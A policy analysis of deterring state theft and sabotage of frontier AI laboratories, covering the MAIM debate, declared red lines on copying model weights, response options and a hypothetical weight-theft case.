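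MAIM depends on foreign governments being able to watch and damage AI laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. They think that if a country hardened its projects and refused to be transparent, others could fairly take this as proof of hostile intent. A laboratory at RAND's highest security level, with sealed rooms, no internet connection and staff living on site, might look to the Chinese government much like the last stage before a bid for dominance.

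*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a regime based on threats of sabotage would still need laboratories secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but open enough for governments to see and sabotage each other's projects. On RAND's scale that would be somewhere around SL3, which should stop crime syndicates but not a leading state. Barnett and Scher call the stability of such a regime ambiguous and rate its risk of war as high. Automation may also give criminals tools as good as a state's, in which case no level of security would keep criminals out while letting states in.

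Mazarr doubts that MAIM's threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious moment to strike. A country that reached superintelligence before its rivals noticed could also stop them from attacking. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studied the other with near-paranoid intensity. They also argued that the threat might not deter, because a country that gave up its project would lose as much as one whose project was sabotaged.

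Poor visibility is also a problem for MAIM. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments will find it harder to observe one another's progress than the theory's proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that uncertainty and sudden breakthroughs would endanger any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They add that a red line can deter without being exact, since no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

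That reply is convincing about red lines but less so about visibility. A government can judge the damage from an attack on a power grid, but it may have only a few intercepted messages from which to judge whether a foreign laboratory has automated its research. Sarah Kreps, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sees the main danger in the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge what their rivals have. On that view, it is useful for each side to see some of the other's work, even if neither plans to sabotage it.

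The case against hardening is weaker than the case for visibility. Mueller concedes in his chapter that a country cannot maximize both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. But he observes that most measures that protect AI projects add little to a country's ability to attack, so they give rivals little more to fear. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put resilience ahead of both winning the race and slowing it. Mazarr likewise wants the United States to harden and disperse its AI infrastructure, and to promise not to attack China's.

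Securing model weights against theft also leaves much of MAIM's threat in place. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Even if a laboratory made its weights almost impossible to copy, foreign satellites could still find its buildings and missiles could still hit them. But foreign governments would no longer know what its models could do, and their fears might grow.

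Mazarr criticises MAIM, but his alternative still involves spying, because it includes the fullest possible knowledge of AI programmes in China and elsewhere. American leaders who accepted that advice could hardly claim that all foreign spying on their own laboratories was unacceptable. They could try to treat monitoring a project differently from copying it, since a spy can learn how far a rival has got without stealing several terabytes of model weights. But the same break-in can serve either purpose, or prepare for sabotage, and a laboratory that finds an intruder in its network may not know for weeks what the intruder intended.

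## What a declared policy on AI theft would say

American officials have threatened consequences for stealing AI without saying which acts would bring which consequences. In its national cyber strategy of March 2026, the administration promised to use "all instruments of national power" against cyber threats and not to confine its responses to cyberspace (TechRadar, *American Power will finally stand up in cyberspace*). In April, Michael Kratsios wrote about distillation, "We will be taking action to protect American innovation" (Fox Business, *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*). In his memorandum, he promised only to explore ways to "hold foreign actors accountable" (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). A Chinese official could not learn from these statements how the United States would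 respond if China copied a model's weights.

Gekker and colleagues point out that if the United States stays silent and responds only after a theft, it runs the risks of escalation without having had the chance to prevent the theft. It would have to decide what it wants to prevent before it could declare a policy.

### Stopping espionage or steering it

A government could try to stop all foreign spying on its AI developers, stop a few particular acts, or make spying harder and less rewarding. British military doctrine reserves *absolute deterrence* for acts that a state cannot allow under any circumstances. *Restrictive deterrence* covers acts that it would like to prevent but could not stop completely without unacceptable sacrifices, and the doctrine suggests espionage as an example.

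The British analyst who judged the American campaign against Chinese hacking a partial success would stop talking about deterring cyber espionage in general. Intelligence agencies cannot do their job without hacking, so threats will not make them give it up. The analyst prefers shaping, which includes exposing hackers' methods, disrupting their operations, deceiving them, and telling rival governments which targets would cause the most trouble if hacked. The analyst would reserve deterrence for "the intolerable". A government might tell a rival that spying on a military network is unwelcome but expected, while stealing test data from a virology laboratory is intolerable.

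This is a good argument against promising to stop cyber espionage, but a weaker one against a threat that covers only a few targets, because an intelligence service can leave one kind of file alone without giving up hacking. An unreleased model's weights could be such a file. But if a foreign government expects those weights to decide which country is strongest, it may ignore the threat, and shaping may be the only option left.

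### Persistent engagement

The American military's main alternative to deterrence in cyberspace is *persistent engagement*, which means continually disrupting hostile hackers instead of threatening to retaliate if they attack. Soesanto traces the idea to the scholars Richard Harknett and Emily Goldman, who argued in 2016 that a defender in cyberspace can at best achieve a draw because attackers keep coming. US Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement in 2018.

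Before that year's congressional elections, Cyber Command messaged Russian military intelligence operatives directly and temporarily disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation. Before the 2020 election it sabotaged the servers controlling Trickbot, a criminal network of infected computers. The Internet Research Agency and Trickbot both recovered. Soesanto notes that these were isolated operations against expected threats, whereas the theory calls for constant pressure. No public evidence shows whether the operations deterred anyone.

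A brief interruption could still help against AI theft. Copying out a frontier model's weights unnoticed may take weeks, so disabling the thief's relay server halfway through could leave an incomplete and probably useless copy. Disruption can do much less once the whole copy has arrived, and it cannot stop an engineer from taking an idea home.

The White House (2026) made "Shape Adversary Behavior" the first of six pillars in its March cyber strategy and promised companies incentives to disrupt hostile networks. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026) connects this pillar to Defend Forward, an earlier Pentagon policy of defeating hackers before they reach American networks. It adds that US law generally still forbids companies from breaking into other people's computers.

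In August the White House authorised private companies to join offensive cyber operations under government direction, which drew warnings about escalation and attribution (Coker, 2026, *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*). The authorisation covers operations against foreign criminal groups, so it would not let an AI developer attack an intelligence service that had stolen from it. That limit seems wise, because if a company misidentified the thief and attacked another state's servers, that state would probably blame Washington.

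### How experts ranked a deterrence strategy first

The July 2026 agenda by Irregular, RAND and others is the clearest expert call for a formal strategy, but its ranking of projects is less decisive than it looks. Gekker and colleagues held five interviews to help draw up a list of projects, then invited 14 people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) to a workshop. Participants rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Before averaging, the researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to reflect the wording of the scoring guide, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4.

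A national deterrence strategy averaged 46.89, just ahead of sharing threat intelligence with AI laboratories, at 46.75. Participants could skip projects, and an average of 46.89 is possible only if nine people rated the strategy, giving it four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2, which average 4.0 on the original scale. By the same reasoning, twelve people probably rated intelligence sharing and gave it an average of about 4.3. The strategy therefore ranked first only because the ratings were converted to another scale. Its ratings also varied more than those of any other project in the top ten.

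Irregular's commercial interest is less of a concern here. Its staff helped design the method, but the paper does not list deterrence among the recommendations that could expand Irregular's business. RAND also told its independent reviewers about the conflicts of interest and asked them to look for bias.

Gekker and colleagues propose a detailed, largely classified framework to guide officials and a short, deliberately less specific public statement to influence foreign governments. No office is responsible for producing either document. The work would involve the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies, and the State, Treasury, Commerce and Defense departments.

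The classified framework could settle in advance who decides on a response and how quickly, without revealing the penalty to a thief. But foreign governments cannot see a secret plan, so they will judge the public statement by what Washington does after the first theft.

### Which acts cross the line

Copying model weights is the easiest act to forbid, because the harm is permanent and copying several terabytes is clearly deliberate. American intelligence agencies would also give up fairly little by following the same rule, since several leading Chinese laboratories already publish their weights. Sabotage of a training run or data centre is similarly easy to condemn, but the United States would have to forgo sabotaging foreign laboratories too, which advocates of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would resist.

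Algorithmic insights are harder to write a rule for because they also spread legitimately. A workable rule would forbid the means, such as bribery, hacking and planted employees, rather than possession of the knowledge.

Forbidding only the hacking of model weights would be a mistake, because a foreign service could bribe an employee for them instead. Lohn testified that China's leaders seem to treat hacking as one of many ways to obtain American technology, alongside buying data from vendors and intercepting it in transit.

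The responses would also have to differ. Gekker and colleagues want outside researchers to work out principles for matching them to acts, without a rigid public list. A classified framework might start from something like this illustration:

| Act | Aim | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Observing a laboratory's progress without copying weights or secret methods | Shape | Disruption, deception, quiet expulsions |
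| Distillation through false accounts | Deter the company, shape the state | Sanctions on the company and its resellers |
| Bribery or hacking to obtain secret methods | Deter | Prosecution, expulsions, sanctions on companies that use them |
| Copying weights | Deter | All of the above, plus limits on the sponsor's access to computing |
| Publishing stolen weights | Deter | The heaviest economic penalties, held back until then |
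| Sabotage | Deter | Economic penalties and, for serious damage, military options |

The response should also depend on whether a government ordered the act or merely tolerated it, and on how confident investigators are. Without that flexibility, officials might have to choose between an excessive penalty and none.

### How exact the line should be

Vytautas Keršanskas, a Lithuanian defence adviser, recommends keeping exact limits secret so that adversaries cannot operate just below them. The British analyst considers this contradictory, because a government cannot deter an act without making clear what the act is, but accepts that rigid public categories would invite hackers to stay just inside them. The 2015 pledge had a related weakness, because whether a theft broke it depended on what the thief meant to do with the stolen files.

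A declared policy would leave less worth stealing just below its threshold if the threshold depended on the kind of file taken rather than its value. Suppose the United States promised to punish any theft worth more than $100 million. A spy could take a smaller model, or steal a large one in parts, and then dispute the valuation. If the United States instead promised to respond to any copying of unreleased model weights, a thief could still take training code, but would need the chips and data to use it.

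The government could instead keep its response uncertain. Gekker and colleagues similarly suggest that a government can combine clear red lines with undisclosed response options. Foreign officials would know what to avoid but could not calculate whether a theft was worth the penalty. A firm line has a drawback, because the government would have to respond even to the theft of an obsolete model. The response could be mild, but doing nothing would show other potential thieves that the line might not be enforced.

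### What companies and allies would owe

A promise to punish thieves could make companies careless about security. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies. A declared policy could require minimum security from any company it protects. Fines would be a better penalty for careless companies than refusing to respond when a dangerous model is stolen, because the public would also suffer from a refusal.

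Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models, those that pose systemic risk, to protect them from theft (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). An accompanying code of practice calls for encryption, access controls, protection against insiders and independent testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have voluntarily promised to secure their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitments.

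Companies would also have to report thefts promptly and preserve the evidence. In return, the government could limit what it does with their information. In its September 2026 strategy, the FBI pledges to "pursue the actor, not the victim" and to collect evidence by the least intrusive feasible means, according to Mondaq's *Declassified* (2026). The pledge might reassure a laboratory that fears investigators will search its systems for unrelated offences, but it would not protect the laboratory from shareholder lawsuits or the loss of customers.

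Allies matter because a thief may route stolen files through their networks and run the model in their data centres. Soesanto counts only a handful of governments that have publicly attributed hacking, mainly the United States and its closest intelligence partners, sometimes joined by countries such as Japan and the Netherlands. Exposure usually led hackers to change their methods. Soesanto found only one state-linked group that disappeared, after an anonymous group exposed it.

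Joint accusations therefore need joint penalties, such as closing data centres in several countries to a laboratory that uses stolen weights. Allies would reasonably ask for something in return. France might want Washington to respond to a theft from the French developer Mistral and to promise not to spy on the company. That promise would be harder to make than a joint statement about China, because allies spy on one another, as Edward Snowden's leaks showed.

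### A hypothetical theft of weights

No confirmed theft of model weights had been publicly documented as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so this case is invented. A foreign intelligence service gets into an American laboratory and copies an unreleased 4-terabyte model at 2 megabytes a second, which takes about 23 days. If the laboratory noticed on day 14, the thief would have about 60 per cent of the model, and Cyber Command might disable the server relaying the files before the rest was copied. In this case, the laboratory notices a week after the last file has gone.

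The policy requires the victim to report the theft within 24 hours and keep its logs. The FBI, which says it can deploy specialists within hours of a major incident, traces the files to a server in an allied country, whose government agrees to seize the server. Six weeks later, American intelligence agencies conclude with high confidence that a provincial security bureau hired a contractor to steal the files. Their best evidence comes from an agent they cannot expose.

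The United States first tells the foreign government privately what it knows and what it wants. It demands that the service not publish the weights or pass them to any company, and that the contractor stop attacking American laboratories. It does not demand that the service delete the model, because nobody could verify that. It also explains which penalties will follow each violation.

Washington then sanctions the contractor, citing the seized server and its own technical evidence, and expels any embassy officers who helped. It holds back its most damaging measures so that it can still threaten them while the thief decides what to do next. A commercial laboratory that expected to gain $300 million from the stolen model, and saw a 50% chance that the United States would punish it for using the model, would refuse it if the penalty exceeded $600 million. Punishing every laboratory in the country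 immediately would remove that reason to refuse.

The theft itself must also carry a serious penalty, or the next service will conclude that it can steal a model with little consequence as long as it doesn't share it. The government could limit the bureau's access to foreign computing by sanctioning the companies that supply it, and offer to lift the sanctions after two years without another linked intrusion. Investigators can judge whether that condition has been met better than they can judge whether the model has been deleted. No stage of this response would prevent the intelligence service from using the model secretly.

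The framework is most likely to fail when the president must decide whether to act, especially if the two governments are negotiating over trade. It could require the president either to impose the planned penalties within 60 days of attribution or to explain the delay to the congressional intelligence committees. A later president could drop the deadline if it existed only in an executive document, so it would be more credible if Congress wrote it into law.

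### Whether a declaration would advertise the target

Gekker and colleagues raise the possibility that naming AI assets as protected could backfire by showing foreign governments how valuable and vulnerable those assets are. A general announcement would probably reveal little, because American intelligence agencies already described AI as a priority target for foreign services in 2024, and a presidential memorandum that October made protecting AI from those services a "top-tier intelligence priority".

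A detailed public list of assets would be more dangerous than a general description, because it could direct spies to particular laboratories, models or buildings. The public statement could name kinds of assets and leave the detailed list to the classified framework. It should also avoid exaggerating what the best model could do, because that would make theft look more worthwhile.

Failing to enforce a declared red line would do more damage than the publicity. If the administration had publicly promised to punish the companies it kept off the Entity List in 2026, its inaction would have been much easier to see. Washington should therefore declare only the red lines it would enforce even during a trade negotiation, even if that means leaving out most distillation.
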